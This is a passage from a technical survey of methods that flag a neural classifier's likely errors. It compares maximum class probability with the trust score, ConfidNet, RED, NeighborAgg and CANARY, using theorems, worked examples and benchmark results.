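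The last row follows the code Google (2018) released for the method, which uses the second-nearest example of each class instead of the nearest. A single stray example then has little influence even without a filter, although two stray examples close together would still distort the score. The code also offers a different filter, which Jiang and colleagues did not test. It removes examples whose neighbours mostly have other labels.

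A trust score above 1 means that the predicted class is the nearest one, so a nearest-neighbour classifier would return the same label. If the score is below 1, that classifier would return the rival class. The further the score is from 1, the greater the relative difference between the distances to the two classes. The score has no upper limit, and multiplying all distances by the same number leaves it unchanged.

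The rival class depends on the predicted label. After the filter, it is fox if the network predicts "cat", and dog if the network predicts "fox". It may not be the class with the second-highest softmax probability, because the calculation doesn't use those probabilities. The open-source library Alibi returns the rival class with the score (Seldon, *TrustScores*). Seldon's *Trust Scores applied to MNIST* tests a weak digit classifier that is right 88.6% of the time. Among 1,000 test digits, the five predictions with the lowest trust scores were all wrong, and the rival class was the right digit each time. These were the most extreme cases, so they do not show how often the rival class is right among all flagged predictions.

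### Choosing the space

Distances can come from raw measurements, a network's hidden features, its logits, or a compressed version of any of these, and the choice determines which examples count as near. In a table that lists income in euros and age in years, a €100 difference in income outweighs a 60-year difference in age unless someone rescales the columns. Seldon warns that nearest-neighbour methods may be unsuitable when features differ greatly in scale, and recommends compressing images first. In the MNIST example, an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a short code, reduces each digit from 784 pixels to 64 numbers.

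For image networks, Jiang and colleagues tried computing the trust score in three spaces: the logits, the layer just before them (128 features in the MNIST network and 512 in the others), and that same layer reduced by principal component analysis (PCA) to the 20 directions in which the features vary most. The results hardly differed. This is compatible with their report that later layers generally work better than earlier ones, because all three spaces come from the end of the network.

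The method has two parameters, k and α. Jiang and colleagues fixed k at 10 and used cross-validation to choose the negative power of 2 for α that best identified wrong labels. The score was not very sensitive to either parameter. On the image datasets they skipped the filter to save time, which left no parameters to choose, and tuning α brought no improvement. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) also skipped the filter when they computed trust scores for ImageNet from the last layer before the logits in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*.

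### Storage and search

MCP needs only the network's output, while the trust score requires storing the training set's features for as long as the classifier is in use. For 1.2 million ImageNet photographs with 768 features each, at four bytes per number, the features take up about 3.7 GB. Compressing each photograph's features to 256 numbers reduces this to 1.2 GB.

Scoring a prediction also requires searching every class. The released code builds a k-d tree for each class, which organises examples by position so that a search can skip most of them. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, timed a neighbour search for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. It took 14 seconds on a graphics processor and 46 seconds on an ordinary processor, while a ResNet-18 network took 47 seconds to classify the same number of images. By their formula, search time grows only with the logarithm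 of the number of examples in a class, but in proportion to the number of classes. A problem with 1,000 classes therefore takes far longer to search than CIFAR-10, which has ten, unless the searches run in parallel.

### How well the filter recovers a class

Jiang and colleagues prove four theorems, the first three of which concern the filter. For each class, they define a high-density set, which is the region left after removing the sparsest fraction α of the class's probability. These three theorems bound the Hausdorff distance between this set and the examples that the filter keeps, which is the largest distance from any point in either set to the nearest point in the other. If this distance is small, every kept example is in or near the high-density set, and every part of that set is near a kept example.

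Theorem 1 covers data that fill a space of D dimensions. With n examples and the largest k that the theorem allows, the error shrinks, apart from logarithmic factors, at the rate

max{n^(−1/(2D)), n^(−1/(2β+D))}

where β describes how the density changes near the edge of the region. The first term is the error in finding the density level that corresponds to α, and the second is the error in tracing the region at that level. The theorem assumes that the density changes regularly near the edge and that the region is nowhere too thin.

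The rate slows sharply as the dimension D grows. If β is 1 and D is at least 2, halving the error bound takes 2^(2D) times as many examples. That is 16 times as many in two dimensions and about a trillion times as many in 20.

Real data may have far fewer than D degrees of freedom, however. Photographs of one object on a turntable under a dimmable lamp have thousands of pixels, but they vary only in the object's angle and the lamp's brightness, so their intrinsic dimension d is 2. By Theorem 2, the rate depends on d instead of D if the examples lie on a smooth surface of dimension d. For the photographs, halving the limit takes 16 times as many examples, however many pixels each one has. The algorithm stays the same and does not need the value of d.

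Theorem 3 allows a fraction η of the examples to be noise that spreads through all D dimensions. The rate still depends only on d if α is larger than η, so that the filter can remove the noise. With 5% noise and an α of 10%, the filter leaves approximately the clean data minus its sparsest (0.10 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05) = 5.3%.

Jiang and colleagues and Kaur and colleagues computed trust scores for images without the filter, so α was zero and the condition on α was not met. Theorem 3 therefore does not cover those scores, and neither does Theorem 4, which relies on Theorem 3. The theorems also assume that the training examples are independent draws from the underlying distribution, but a network's hidden features have been fitted to those same examples, so the training examples may cluster more tightly by class in those features than new inputs do.

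### From distance to the Bayes-optimal label

Theorem 4 connects the trust score to the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable class. It needs an assumption about how distance relates to probability. For any input x and any two classes i and j,

if d(x, i) / d(x, j) < 1 − γ, then P(i | x) > P(j | x)

Here d is the distance to a class's true high-density set, and γ is a margin between 0 and 1. In words, a class that is closer by a sufficient margin must also be more probable.

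Under this assumption, two statements hold with high probability for every input and every classifier, given enough training data. Leaving out the estimation error, they are:

- if the trust score is below 1 − γ, the label differs from the Bayes-optimal one
- if the trust score is above 1/(1 − γ), the label is the Bayes-optimal one

With a γ of 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.25, and the theorem supports no conclusion for scores between them. In the proof, a score below 0.8 means that the rival class is closer than the predicted class by more than the margin, so the rival is more probable and the predicted class cannot be the most probable one. A score above 1.25 means that the predicted class is closer than the rival by more than the margin. Every other class is at least as far away as the rival, so the predicted class is the most probable.

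The full theorem makes both limits stricter because the filter only approximates the true regions. In the example of the new photograph, the true distances are 2 to the foxes and 5 to the cats, so the trust score of "cat" should be 0.40. If each measured distance can be off by 0.5, the measured score could be anywhere from 1.5/5.5 = 0.27 to 2.5/4.5 = 0.56. The lower limit then drops from 0.80 to 0.67.

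Nobody can verify the margin assumption for real photographs, and it can fail because the distances don't account for how common each class is. A rash may lie nearer to the typical cases of a very rare disease than to those of eczema and still be much more likely to be eczema. Where the high-density sets of two classes overlap, both true distances are zero and their ratio is undefined, so the theorem doesn't apply to those inputs, even though overlap is a common source of errors.

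### Agreement is not correctness

Jiang and colleagues state that Theorem 4 does not guarantee that the trust score can predict misclassification. The score can only predict when a classifier "is making an unreasonable decision", which differs from misclassification wherever the Bayes-optimal label is wrong.

Suppose 80 of 100 moles with identical measurements are benign and 20 are malignant. Their measurements lie at a distance of 1 from the benign region and 2 from the malignant one. The Bayes-optimal label is "benign", and a network that predicts it gets a trust score of 2 for every mole. Theorem 4 correctly implies that the network agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, but 20 of its labels are wrong. If the network labelled every mole "malignant", each label would get a trust score of 0.5, although 20 would be right.

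The margin assumption also concerns only which class is more probable, not how much more probable it is. It holds whether the benign share is 51% or 99%, so with two classes, labels with a high trust score can still be wrong almost 50% of the time. If the true probabilities were known, MCP would rank a label with a 99% chance of being right above one with a 51% chance, but the trust score could be 2 for both. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the trust score is an optimal failure flag, even with unlimited training data.

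### From small tables to photographs

Jiang and colleagues ran experiments to test whether the trust score detects errors in practice. They began with five datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly small datasets, and three kinds of classifier: neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. In each run, they randomly split a dataset into two halves, prepared the trust score on one and tested it on the other.

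They tested high and low scores separately. To see whether high scores identify correct labels, they calculated the share of predictions above a given percentile, such as the 80th, that were right. To see whether low scores identify errors, they calculated the share of the lowest-scoring predictions that were wrong. The trust score did better than the classifier's confidence across the datasets and classifiers.

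The trust score also beat a simpler baseline, the distance to the nearest class divided by the distance to the second-nearest. This ratio ignores the predicted label, so for the photograph at (4, 5) it is 2/4 = 0.5 after the filter, whether the network predicts "cat" or "fox". This suggests that much of the trust score's value comes from checking the network's label against the neighbours, beyond measuring how ambiguous the input is.

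Jiang and colleagues trained a neural network on a dataset of handwritten digits for different numbers of steps and averaged 20 runs at each stage. The trust score outperformed confidence at every stage, but by less as accuracy rose. They conclude that the trust score adds less when the model is better.

On larger image datasets, the trust score brought little or no improvement. Jiang and colleagues used convolutional networks with accuracies of 99.1% on MNIST, 95.5% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and 70.5% on CIFAR-100. They report the CIFAR-100 results only in the appendix and call them "essentially a negative result".

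The CIFAR-100 network was the least accurate of the four and made about 2,950 errors on 10,000 test images, so high accuracy cannot explain its result. Jiang and colleagues offer the high dimension of the data as an explanation. But the number of features cannot be the whole explanation, because compressing them to 20 did not help, and 20 is well within the range of the tabular datasets on which later studies found the trust score useful.

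Shin and Kim offer another explanation, based on tests with ImageNet networks. Because training pushes the features of different classes apart so that the final layer can separate them, distances between classes in that space mostly repeat what MCP already measures. Comparing an input with its predicted class instead of with all training examples raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when they scored predictions by distance alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined the distance with MCP.

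*ShiftGuard* suggests a similar reason why adding the distance to class centres did not improve on MCP. Its network had fitted the training data almost perfectly, so confident predictions tended to have features close to those centres, which would make the distances partly redundant with MCP. However, the rank correlation between distance and MCP was only about 0.39, so redundancy explains the result only if much of the remaining variation in the distances is noise. *ShiftGuard* presents this explanation as a hypothesis and notes that a trust score might behave differently.

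### Later neighbourhood scores

The trust score summarises a neighbourhood with two distances and combines them using a fixed formula. NeighborAgg, which Xiong and colleagues introduced in 2022, learns the formula instead. It finds the K nearest training examples in every class and converts each distance into a similarity, exp(−distance). With ten classes and K = 10, this gives 100 similarities. A small network combines these with the classifier's ten probabilities and returns one value per class. The value for the predicted class is the prediction's score.

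Unlike the ratio, the similarities depend on absolute distance. Distances of 2 and 5 give the same trust score as distances of 20 and 50, but the first pair has similarities of 0.135 and 0.007, while the second pair's are both practically zero. NeighborAgg can also learn how many neighbours matter for each class and how much weight to give the classifier's output. On a dataset of satellite measurements, classes with high weights on neighbours tended to have low weights on the classifier's probabilities (a correlation of −0.90).

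The table compares the AUROC of the two neighbourhood scores on some of the datasets that Xiong and colleagues used.

| Dataset | Classifier | Trust score | NeighborAgg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, 16 measurements | Logistic regression | 95.8% | 99.1% |
| Satellite data, 36 measurements | Neural network | 88.1% | 91.8% |
| Credit card default, 23 measurements | Neural network | 60.2% | 69.7% |
| MNIST | Convolutional network | 96.4% | 96.4% |
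| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 87.5% |

The gains are larger on tabular data than on images. On the credit card data, most of the gain probably comes from the classifier's own output, since MCP alone reaches 69.0%. Unlike the trust score, NeighborAgg also needs labelled validation examples for training. Because that training rewards a high value for the true class, NeighborAgg is in effect a second classifier.

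*Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities* (2025) adapts the trust score to random forests, which combine many decision trees. It measures nearness by proximities, which are similarities derived from the forest itself, so there is no separate feature space to choose. One of its scores, RF-ICE, depends on how often the forest misclassified nearby examples, weighted by proximity. The trust score, by contrast, uses the neighbours' labels but not whether the classifier got them right. A deep network that fits its training set almost perfectly leaves few training errors to count, so applying RF-ICE's approach to it would need separate labelled examples. A second score is closer to the trust score and compares an example's highest proximities to one class with its highest proximities to all others.

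Kaur and colleagues applied the unchanged trust score to a new task, conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels designed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Standard conformal prediction reaches that probability on average but not for some kinds of input, especially when the network is confident and wrong. They therefore adjusted the sets according to both MCP and the trust score.

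If the trust score carries useful information, a low score should go with a true class that is far down the network's list of probabilities. The rank correlation between the trust score and the true class's position was −0.53 on ImageNet and −0.43 on Places365, a collection of scenes, but only −0.29 on a version of Places365 in which some classes have very few examples. On ImageNet, the adjustment reduced the average gap between actual and intended coverage across groups of inputs with similar MCP and trust scores from 6.4 to 4.4 percentage points, but the average prediction set grew from about 4 labels to 22.

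The newest of these methods, CANARY, builds on Shin and Kim's finding that distances between classes add little to MCP. It applies PCA to the features of correctly classified training examples and discards the 512 directions with the most variation, which contain most of the differences between classes. For ViT-B/16, this leaves 256 directions. In the remaining directions, CANARY measures the distance from the input to its 100th-nearest neighbour in the predicted class. A large distance means the input is unusual for that class in ways that MCP hardly reflects.

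CANARY then converts MCP and the distance to a common scale by comparing each with its values on correctly classified validation images. If m and r are the results, with high values for typical inputs, the combined score is

w ln m + (1 − w) ln r

Shin and Kim chose the weight w on ordinary validation images. It ranged from 0.95 for networks where MCP ranked predictions well to 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4, where it did less well. They tested each of five networks on 77 sets of corrupted or unusual images. CANARY matched or beat MCP on e-AURC in 382 of the 385 cases, but the gains were small. Average AUROC rose from 83.2% to 84.1% on EfficientNet-B4, and by less than 0.1 percentage points on ViT-B/16.

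CANARY searches only the predicted class, so it also takes less compute than the trust score but does not identify a rival class.

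## Which flag catches more errors?

On most deep image classifiers, maximum class probability (MCP) ranks errors better than the trust score does. The trust score has done better on a very small network, on some tabular datasets and on a few kinds of unusual images. Several newer scores improve on both, but the gain is small where MCP already works well.

### First comparisons on shared networks

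In 2019, Corbière and colleagues computed both scores for the same trained networks, mostly using designs that Jiang and colleagues had used a year earlier. The table gives AUPR-Error, a metric that focuses on detecting errors. The last column is for ConfidNet, which Corbière and colleagues proposed in the same paper. CamVid is a set of road scenes in which the network labels every pixel.

| Dataset and network | MCP | Trust score | ConfidNet |
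|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, perceptron with one hidden layer | 37.70% | 52.18% | 57.37% |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 35.05% | 35.88% | 45.89% |
| SVHN, small convolutional network | 48.18% | 43.32% | 50.72% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 45.36% | 38.10% | 49.94% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 71.99% | 66.82% | 73.68% |
| CamVid, SegNet | 48.53% | 20.42% | 50.51% |

Only figures in the same row are comparable, because AUPR-Error rises with the error rate. The trust score beat MCP by 14 points on the MNIST perceptron but did worse than MCP on all four harder datasets. The CamVid result is the weakest evidence about the score itself, because Corbière and colleagues searched for neighbours in only a small sample of the training pixels. Searching all of them would have taken too long.

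The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate is the share of wrong predictions that a threshold accepts when it accepts 95% of the correct ones. On CIFAR-10, this rate is 48% for MCP, 56% for the trust score and 45% for ConfidNet.

The large gap on the perceptron almost disappears in AUROC, which was 97.1% for MCP and 97.5% for the trust score. When errors are rare, a few correct predictions ranked among the errors can lower precision a lot but AUROC very little. Suppose a network makes 200 errors in 10,000 predictions. A flag that marks all 200 errors and 200 correct predictions has a precision of 50%. Removing 100 of the false alarms raises precision to 67% but adds at most 100/9,800, or about one percentage point, to AUROC.

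Part of the gap was also chance. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, repeated the image classification experiments and averaged five runs. On the perceptron, AUPR-Error was 47.3% for MCP and 52.1% for the trust score, and the difference in AUROC was smaller than the variation between runs. On the small convolutional network, the trust score fell slightly behind MCP. It still trailed MCP by 6.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.5 points on CIFAR-100.

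### True class probability and ConfidNet

ConfidNet addresses a weakness of MCP, which is high by construction even when the predicted label is wrong. The probability the network gave to the right class, which Corbière and colleagues call the true class probability (TCP), would be a better signal because it is usually low when the network errs. TCP equals MCP when the prediction is correct and cannot exceed it when the prediction is wrong.

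With K classes, two thresholds settle some cases completely:

- if TCP is above 1/2, the label is right, because no other class can have a higher probability
- if TCP is below 1/K, the label is wrong, because the largest of K probabilities that add up to one is at least 1/K

If the photograph with probabilities of 0.66 for cat, 0.24 for fox and 0.10 for dog shows a fox, TCP is 0.24, which is below 1/3, so the label "cat" must be wrong. When TCP is between 1/3 and 1/2, the label may be right or wrong. With an output of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the label is correct if TCP is 0.40 and wrong if it is 0.35. The two thresholds coincide when there are two classes, but with 1,000 classes the undecided range runs from 0.001 to 0.5. On CIFAR-10, Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap between the TCPs of correct and wrong predictions. They suggest that this is due to overconfidence, since a network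 that gives a wrong label nearly all the probability leaves almost none for the right one.

Nobody can compute TCP for a new input without knowing the right class, and anyone who knows it has no need for a flag. ConfidNet therefore estimates TCP from the input. Its training has two stages:

1. Freeze the trained classifier and attach a second network of five layers to its last hidden features. Train this second network to output each training example's TCP, using the squared difference as the loss.
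2. Copy the part of the classifier that extracts features, and fine-tune the copy together with the second network at a low learning rate. The original classifier still makes the predictions, so the labels don't change.

The second stage raised AUPR-Error from 72.7% to 73.7% on CIFAR-100, but it requires running a second feature extractor on every input.

The choice of loss determines what ConfidNet can learn. A squared-error loss is lowest when the estimate equals the average TCP of inputs with the same features. If q(k) is the true probability of class k and p(k) is the network's estimate, that average is

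Σ q(k) p(k)

If the network's probabilities are exact, q(k) equals p(k) and the average becomes Σ p(k)², which is 0.50 for the cat photograph. This sum ranks predictions in the same order as the negative Gini index, so ConfidNet can add information only by learning where the network's probabilities are wrong.

ConfidNet has few errors to learn from because a deep network fits its training set so well. The CIFAR-100 network was 95.6% accurate on its training images and 66.0% accurate on validation images. Corbière and colleagues found that training ConfidNet on held-out images usually gave worse results. With a tenth of the data held out, AUPR-Error on the MNIST perceptron fell from 59.7% to 38.2%, below MCP's 47.3%. An accurate network also makes few errors on a small held-out set. The held-out set helped only on CIFAR-100, where the network often erred on new images, and the gain was 0.3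 points. The shortage of errors may also explain why TCP worked better as a training target than a right-or-wrong label, since TCP also reflects how close the network came to the right answer.

ConfidNet's gain also varied in later tests. *Failure Prediction by Confidence Estimation of Uncertainty-Aware Dirichlet Networks* (Tsiligkaridis, 2020) compared MCP with a learned TCP on four datasets. With ordinary networks, replacing MCP with the learned TCP raised AUPR-Error from 52.0% to 71.6% on CIFAR-10, but only from 83.5% to 85.9% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, AUPR-Error fell from 47.1% to 46.4%.

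### RED: predicting the error of MCP

RED (residual-based error detection) keeps the maximum class probability (MCP) and learns a correction to it. Qiu and Miikkulainen presented the method in 2022 in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*. Each training example gets a target of 1 if the classifier labelled it correctly and 0 if not, and the residual is this target minus MCP. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value from the values at similar points, then estimates the residual for a new input. It treats two examples as similar if both their inputs and softmax outputs are close. The score is MCP plus the estimated residual.

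Suppose the training examples most similar to the cat photograph each had an MCP of 0.66, and the network labelled half of them correctly. Their average residual is 0.50 − 0.66 = −0.16, so RED's score for the photograph is about 0.50. For an input far from all training examples, the estimated residual is close to zero, so the score is close to MCP. The variance of the Gaussian process's estimate is high for such inputs, so it can serve as a second score. This variance detected house numbers among CIFAR-10 photographs somewhat better than MCP did.

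Qiu and Miikkulainen tested RED on 125 mostly tabular datasets from the UCI repository. They ranked eight scores by AUROC on each dataset. RED had the best average rank (1.65), ahead of MCP (2.80), the entropy of the softmax output (3.26) and the trust score (3.76). ConfidNet came sixth (5.97). RED was significantly better than MCP on 61 datasets and significantly worse on one.

The trust score's rank varied more than any other method's. The trust score significantly beat RED on 17 datasets, while MCP did so on only one, but the trust score also came last on several. A user with tabular data may therefore gain a lot from the trust score, but should first compare it with MCP on labelled examples.

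On images, the results contradict those of 2019. The table compares AUPR-Error, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset and network | MCP | Trust score | ConfidNet | RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 47.0% | 48.7% | 45.7% | 49.8% |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 48.7% | 51.1% | 48.3% | 52.5% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG19 | 71.8% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 73.4% |

Here the trust score beats MCP every time, and ConfidNet does so only on CIFAR-100. Qiu and Miikkulainen gave every method the network's logits. They suggest that the trust score did better than in the 2019 experiments because those had computed it from many more features. But Jiang and colleagues had found that the trust score hardly changed between the logits and the layer before them, so the number of features is not a proven explanation. On CIFAR-10 with VGG16, MCP performed about as well in both sets of experiments while the trust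 score improved by more than ten points, so the difference probably came from how each team computed the trust score, not from the networks. Using only the logits may also have held ConfidNet back, since it normally uses the richer hidden features.

RED cannot learn which predictions are wrong if the classifier labels all its training and validation examples correctly, because every target is then 1.

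### Benchmarks across many scores

A new method usually wins in the paper that introduces it, so comparisons by researchers who aren't proposing a method are more informative. Jaeger and colleagues ran a large comparison of this kind on image classifiers in 2022. They tested scores from several fields that had rarely compared their methods with each other, and they covered several sources of failure, including changes in the data. Maximum class probability (MCP) was the best method overall.

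*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) reached a similar conclusion after testing nine scores on six medical image datasets, with images ranging from 28 × 28 to 512 × 512 pixels. The nine included softmax-based scores, Bayesian uncertainty estimates and scores computed from a network's hidden features. Some beat MCP on individual datasets, but none did so consistently. Scores that did well at calibration or at detecting out-of-distribution inputs were not reliably good at detecting misclassifications. The benchmark does not cover every published score, so a better one may exist.

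The pattern extends to video. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested networks that recognise actions from video frames and optical flow, a record of how each part of the picture moves. On Kinetics-600, the largest of its four collections, maximum class probability had an AUROC of 87.3%, against 86.9% for entropy, 81.3% for the maximum logit and 80.1% for the energy score. On EPIC-Kitchens, which shows people cooking, the AUROCs of the four scores were within half a point of each other.

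Liu and colleagues also found that comparing MCPs across networks gives a warning sign that a single MCP does not. They trained separate classifiers on the frames and on the optical flow, and compared their MCPs with the combined network's. The combined MCP was lower than at least one of the separate ones far more often for wrong predictions than for correct ones. Conflicting evidence from the two sources could explain the drop.

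### Twenty scores in 2026

Shin and Kim's October 2026 comparison is the most detailed recent one. They computed 20 scores for five ImageNet networks under 77 conditions each, giving 385 combinations of network and condition. Seventy-five of the conditions apply one of 15 corruptions, such as blur or snow, at one of five strengths. The other two use ImageNet-A, which contains unaltered but very difficult photographs, and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same kinds of objects.

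The table averages the results over the 77 conditions. Higher AUROC and lower e-AURC are better. The trust score's averages for ResNet-50 and Swin-B are calculated from the results Shin and Kim list for each group of corruptions.

| Network | AUROC: MCP | Trust score | CANARY | e-AURC × 1,000: MCP | Trust score | CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 85.4% | 82.6% | 85.5% | 58.2 | 69.3 | 57.8 |
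| ConvNeXt-B | 85.3% | 83.6% | 85.8% | 61.4 | 62.7 | 56.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 83.9% | 78.4% | 84.0% | 82.3 | 108.4 | 81.3 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.2% | 80.7% | 84.1% | 87.5 | 89.6 | 78.0 |
| Swin-B | 83.0% | 82.7% | 83.8% | 74.2 | 67.4 | 66.6 |

The trust score had a lower average AUROC than MCP on all five networks, but a better e-AURC on Swin-B. It matched or beat MCP in 130 of 385 individual conditions on e-AURC, but in only 17 on AUROC.

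AUROC and e-AURC disagree because e-AURC gives extra weight to errors near the top of the ranking. For example, if ten predictions include two errors, one score might rank the errors 1st and 10th, and another might rank them 4th and 6th. The first score has the higher AUROC, 50% against 44%, because it ranks one error below all the correct predictions. The second has the better AURC, 0.17 against 0.30, because its top three predictions are all correct. The measures also disagree for EfficientNet-B4 on images with simulated bad weather, where the trust score had a better e-AURC than MCP (73.6 against 78.2) but a worse AUROC (82.3% against 83.9%). The trust score probably kept more of the confident errors out of the top ranks but separated right and wrong predictions less well further down.

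The better flag can depend on how many predictions the user accepts. A user who accepts only the most trusted predictions of EfficientNet-B4 might do better with the trust score, while one who rejects only the most doubtful predictions might do better with maximum class probability. The flags are best compared by their selective risk at the intended coverage, measured on images like those in use.

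The trust score is also less predictable. On ImageNet-A, it reached an AUROC of 73.4% with ConvNeXt-B, compared with 69.8% for MCP, but 42.0% with ResNet-50, compared with 55.4% for MCP. A value below 50% means the trust score usually ranked wrong labels above correct ones.

Most of the other scores also did worse than MCP. Apart from CANARY, the best was a version of SIRC, which combines the softmax output with a measure of how unusual the features are. Its average AUROC was at most 0.2 percentage points higher than MCP's on any of the five networks, and it was lower on two.

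### Why class distances mostly repeat MCP

Shin and Kim explain these results by looking at which changes in the features affect MCP. MCP is a single number computed from all the features, so at any input it changes fastest along one direction in feature space. A small step at a right angle to this direction leaves MCP almost unchanged. ViT-B/16 has 768 features, so MCP is insensitive to small steps in the other 767 directions, which Shin and Kim call its blind spot.

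Any smooth score that returns one number is insensitive to 767 directions, so the count is weaker evidence against MCP than it seems. The trust score is insensitive to just as many directions, but different ones. Shin and Kim accept that the argument shows only that a score must vary in directions where MCP does not if it is to add to MCP. Experiments are needed to find which of those directions help detect errors.

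An example network with two features and two classes shows how the scores differ. The logit for "cat" equals the first feature and the logit for "fox" equals minus the first feature, so the second feature does not affect the label. The training cats are close to (3, 0) and the training foxes are close to (−3, 0). The network labels the following three inputs "cat".

| Input | MCP | Trust score | Distance to the cats | Distance in the second feature only |
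|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.98 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.88 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| (2, 4) | 0.98 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 4 |

The first two inputs differ only in the feature that separates the classes. MCP, the trust score and the distance to the cats all signal more doubt about the second input, so the last two add nothing to MCP. The third input has the same MCP as the first, but its second feature is unusual for a cat, which only a distance can reveal. This information improves on MCP if unusual values of the second feature are associated with errors, but it adds noise if the feature records something irrelevant, such as the colour of the background.

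Because training separates the classes along the directions that the final layer uses, a distance that covers all features mostly repeats MCP, as in the first two rows. DINOv2 is an exception that fits this explanation, although one network is weak evidence. It learned its features from images without class labels, so its training was not designed to separate the classes. The trust score's average AUROC over the 77 conditions was slightly higher than MCP's on this network, at 85.4% against 85.2%.

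### What CANARY adds, and how much

CANARY adds to MCP a distance like the one in the last column of the example, measured after removing most of the class separation. The gain is smaller when MCP already ranks predictions well, a pattern that Shin and Kim call the headroom law. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, MCP has an AUROC of 84.8% for EfficientNet-B4 and 87.8% for ViT-B/16. Across the 77 conditions, CANARY raised the average AUROC by 0.88 percentage points for EfficientNet-B4 and 0.08 for ViT-B/16. Given 10,000 random pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction, CANARY would order 88 more pairs correctly than MCP for EfficientNet-B4 and eight more for ViT-B/16.

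The networks differ in many other ways, so Shin and Kim also tested a second ViT-B/16 with the same design and initial training but different fine-tuning. MCP ranked this network's predictions less well (86.5% on ordinary photographs), and CANARY's gain rose to 0.42 points. A user could therefore use labelled ordinary images to estimate CANARY's benefit before collecting unusual ones. The law is based on results from nine networks and has no mathematical derivation, so it may not hold for others.

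CANARY's main strength is that it rarely lowers AUROC. Its largest loss in any of the 385 conditions was 0.02 percentage points, compared with 13.3 for the trust score. Other distances sometimes gained more. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images with a ResNet-18, fDBD, which estimates how far an input is from the boundary between classes, reached 80.1%, compared with 79.6% for CANARY and 79.2% for MCP. But on the ImageNet networks, fDBD was as much as 6.6 points below MCP.

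Removing the class-separating directions matters less than the argument implies. Shin and Kim discarded between none and 90% of the directions, and the AUROC of the combined score changed by at most 0.21 points. When the score includes MCP, keeping the redundant directions neither helps nor hurts much. The comparison with typical examples of the predicted class seems to matter more, particularly for difficult real photographs.

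CANARY misses errors in which the features look typical of the wrong class. For example, if a photograph of a fox produces features typical of cats in every direction, the distance is small and MCP is high, so CANARY accepts the label "cat". On ImageNet-A, CANARY improved on MCP for all five networks, but its AUROC ranged from only 56% to 71%.

### When adding distance makes detection worse

*ShiftGuard*, published in November 2026, seems to contradict the results for CANARY. Its experiment also combined a feature distance with confidence, but error detection got worse. The classifier was a ResNet-18 that made 708 errors on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

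| Score | AUROC | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted | Errors among the 9,000 most trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 92.3% | 8 | 283 |
| Entropy | 92.3% | 8 | 281 |
| Distance | 82.2% | 48 | 461 |
| MCP and entropy | 92.4% | 8 | 282 |
| MCP, entropy and distance | 88.1% | 34 | 286 |

Adding the distance lowered AUROC by 4.2 percentage points. Repeatedly resampling the test images gave a 95% interval of 3.5 to 4.9 points, so the choice of test images does not explain the loss. The experiment used only one training run, so the interval does not cover variation between runs. Most of the loss was among the most trusted predictions. If the user rejected 1,000 images, the combined score caught 422 of the 708 errors and MCP caught 425.

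The extra errors among the highest-scored predictions make it harder to guarantee a low error rate. *ShiftGuard* uses labelled images to calculate an upper limit on the error rate among accepted predictions, allowing for chance and for the number of thresholds tried. With 1,000 labelled images and a limit of 5%, the user could accept 84.8% of the test images using MCP, 80.6% using MCP combined with distance, and 62.0% using distance alone. With 250 labelled images, the user could still accept 70.8% using MCP, but neither score that used distance met the limit at any threshold.

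*ShiftGuard* measures the distance from the input to the centre of its predicted class, with all 512 features counting equally after rescaling. This distance therefore mixes the class position that MCP already reflects with every other kind of variation, like the fourth column of the example. A centre also describes a class poorly if its members form several groups. A photograph of a white cat can lie far from the average of black and white cats and still be close to many white ones. CANARY first removes much of the class position, then measures the distance to neighbours in the predicted class, which allows for such groups. It also uses all the correctly classified training images, while each centre in *ShiftGuard* is the average of fewer than 100.

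This explains why the distance adds nothing, but not why including it loses four points, since the combination could have ignored a useless signal. The loss probably also comes from the way the signals were combined. *ShiftGuard* uses logistic regression, which fits the probability of an error and does not directly optimize the ranking. MCP averaged 0.981 on the images used for fitting, with a standard deviation of 0.074. Predictions with MCPs of 0.999 and 0.981 therefore differ by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and an ordinary difference in distance can reverse their order. That would explain why the loss is concentrated among confident predictions. *ShiftGuard* offers this as an untested hypothesis.

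CANARY avoids much of this problem by converting MCP to a percentile among correctly classified validation images. If 30% of those images have an MCP below 0.981 and 60% have one below 0.999, the two predictions fall at the 30th and 60th percentiles. CANARY also sets the weight of the distance to maximise AUROC, so a distance that separates errors poorly has little influence on the score.

Even a careful combination rule can do worse than MCP alone. When Shin and Kim used the same rule to combine MCP with another measure of unusual features, one that ignores the predicted class, AUROC fell below that of MCP in six of eight tests, by up to 2.7 points. The type of network also matters. On two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, CANARY's distance alone had an AUROC of only 55% to 57%, compared with about 75% on ViT features, and adding it to MCP raised the average AUROC by at most 0.4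 points. *ShiftGuard* used a similar network on a similar collection of images, so even CANARY's distance might have added little there.

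## Which errors do both flags miss?

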